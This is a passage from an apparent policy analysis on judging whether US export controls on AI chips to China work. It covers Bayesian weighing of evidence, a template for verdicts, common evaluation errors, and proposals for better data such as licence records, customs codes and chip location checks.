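Readers will also start with different opinions of the claim. Given the same three ratios, someone who starts at 3 to 1 against it ends at a 58% probability that it is true, and someone who starts at 3 to 1 in favour ends at 93%. Fairfield and Charman therefore suggest that researchers can report the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds.

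None of these results is decisive. The two researchers recommend measuring evidence in decibels, where each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 10. They would call evidence decisive at around 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, but the example reaches about 6.

The exercise is more useful for finding where people disagree. Suppose a critic thinks news reports exaggerate the number of dropped projects, and cuts the ratio for this evidence from 3 to 1.5. If the price adds no evidence, the odds fall to 1.05 to 1, or about even. The critic and the evaluator now know that they disagree about one number, which a complete list of projects would help settle.

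Without comparing how well evidence fits rival explanations, it is easy to mistake evidence that fits a claim for evidence that supports it. For example, China's rising self-sufficiency in chips is about equally likely whether the controls work or backfire, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Fairfield and Charman (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, found that only 10 of 56 relevant articles in two environmental politics journals tested rival explanations against concrete evidence.

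### A template for the verdict

A verdict should give the size of the effect and what it cost, as well as a probability. The template below has seven entries. The example covers the November 2026 rule and uses the invented list of 100 units of planned computing power from the discussion of dropped projects.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips that they rent abroad |
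| Period | 19 November 2026 to 19 November 2027 |
| Counterfactual | All earlier controls stay in place, but BIS never issues this rule |
| Range | The rule cancelled between 0 and 16 units, most likely 10 |
| Displacement | Another 10 units moved abroad and opened late, and 10 switched to Chinese chips |
| Costs | Lost rent for data centres in Malaysia, lost sales for Nvidia, and the expense of licences and customer checks |
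| Finding that would change the verdict | Similar projects without Chinese customers fail at a rate of 20% a year, so the rule cancelled nothing |

The first entry should come from what officials wrote when they introduced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted both to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models and to keep rented compute from supporting weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, so each aim needs its own template.

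The aim of the controls as a whole is even less clear. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that Washington has not decided whether it wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or only influence how they develop. An evaluator can't settle that question for Washington, but can report a result for each aim.

The entry on costs should include any that could weaken the policy later. Tang and Tran suggest that each extra layer of monitoring gives Beijing another reason to avoid American chips. If they are right, a rule can succeed in its first year but reduce American influence later.

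The last entry is the most useful to a sceptical reader and the one official assessments are most likely to leave out. An evaluator who can't fill it in is probably making a claim that evidence couldn't test.

### Five common errors

- *Moving the goal after the result.* The verdict relies on a measure that officials never mentioned when they announced the rule. If Chinese companies release excellent models in 2027 and officials respond by pointing to Alibaba's slower cloud growth, they have changed the aim.
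- *Judging a rule before stockpiles run out.* The supply of a restricted product holds up after the rule begins, and critics conclude that the rule has failed. Huawei's output in 2026 still depended partly on Korean memory from a stockpile, so it says little about what the memory restrictions will do in 2028.
- *Crediting American rules with Beijing's choices.* Chinese purchases stay low even though BIS has granted licences, as with the H200s held up in Hong Kong. Tang and Tran also cite reports that Beijing has made some approvals of foreign chips conditional on buying Chinese ones, so a company that chooses Huawei may be obeying its own government.
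- *Counting blocked chips as blocked capability.* The verdict goes straight from a number of chips to a claim about models or weapons. For example, it treats every chip with no approval in the licence records as a setback for Chinese AI.
- *Double counting.* The parts add up to more than the whole. If an evaluator estimates that the controls have cost China 3 million H100e, a list of averted projects totalling 5 million must contain some projects twice or some that would never have gone ahead.

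Double counting also affects news reports. The Straits Times and NDTV both carried Bloomberg's reporting on the Aolani loan. Treating the two articles as separate confirmations gives one set of anonymous bankers twice the weight it deserves.

### Better data and what it would cost

Several proposals would replace some of the guesswork with records. The costs in the table are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Cost | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
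|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment plan fixed before a rule begins | Very low | Whether predictions came true | Anything that nobody records |
| Published licence data | Low | How many requests BIS refused, returned or left undecided | Projects for which nobody applied |
| Customs codes for AI chips | Low for one country, higher for several | Flows of chips between countries | Mislabelled goods and rented chips |
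| Customer checks by cloud firms | Moderate, plus a loss of privacy | How much compute Chinese companies rent | Customers who hide or split their orders |
| Chip location checks | Moderate to high | How many chips reach China illegally | Who is using a chip, and most older chips |

Customer checks would probably add the most information, because remote access is the largest and least certain part of China's compute in ChinaTalk's April count. ChinaTalk calls for the customer identity rule that the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, and for a way to make Nvidia disclose who uses the chips of foreign cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of the information, including chip types and hours, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates using them as possible now. Identity checks would need some engineering work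 but no new research.

The November rule provides part of what an evaluator needs. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects chip exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. But the records stay with the companies, so an evaluator would need BIS to collect them and publish a total.

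A customer can also avoid attention by splitting its work among providers. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened thought that if a task could run on about ten separate clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. For the November rule, that would mean about 76 H100s instead of 758. A threshold that low would cover many more university researchers and start-ups, and cloud companies would have to compare behaviour across accounts to find those working together.

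#### Where the chips are

Location checks would help with smuggling, where the biggest unknown is how much investigators detect. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to include in the annual defence package, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, such as inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby group, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster says its staff told him privately that the company could verify chip locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has an interest in the answer too.

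Tang and Tran report that early versions of location-verification technology place a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is precise enough to show that a chip bought for Malaysia is in Beijing, but not to tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen. They also report that Nvidia's own software appears to work only on its Blackwell generation, so it wouldn't find the older H100s and H200s that smugglers have already moved.

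The Chip Security Act may produce little data before 2028. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and makes inspections one option among several. The inspections would be "periodic", which doesn't have to mean random, and operators who know the date can bring missing chips back for the day. An evaluator would need random inspections to estimate the smuggling rate.

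Meters built into chips could record how much work each chip does. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if work began now, they would not be common until sometime between 2032 and 2034.

#### Records that governments already hold

Licence data would be the easiest to collect, since BIS already has it. BIS could publish quarterly totals of requests approved, refused, returned and undecided, without naming the buyers. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would help less. As introduced, it required the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees 30 days before approving certain licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. These notices would leave out refusals, which an evaluator needs most when looking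 for averted projects.

Customs codes are easy to create, but one country's code covers only part of the trade. The United States introduced a code for graphics processors in January 2024. Coyne shows American exports under it to Malaysia rising from about $835,000 in July 2024 to $19.7 million in January 2025. Both amounts are tiny compared with the $1.87 billion of computer systems that Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in March 2025. Most AI chips come from Taiwan and often travel inside servers, so they may never appear under the American code. To cover more of the trade, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore would have to adopt matching codes, preferably with a separate one for servers that contain AI chips. Coyne also recommends linking customs codes more closely to the categories in the export rules.

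An assessment plan costs almost nothing and makes the other data more useful. It would state the aim of the controls, list the projects to follow, choose a control group and set the dates for checking them. BIS's framework already includes a review before a rule takes effect, but that review consists of general questions and makes no prediction. H.R. 8287 would require reports on controls that already exist, when it is too late to set the goal in advance.

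The November rule is already out, but a plan could still be written before most of its effects occur. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and existing data centres don't need their licences until after that date. The three bills in the defence package are not yet law, so Congress or BIS could still publish a plan for them before they take effect.
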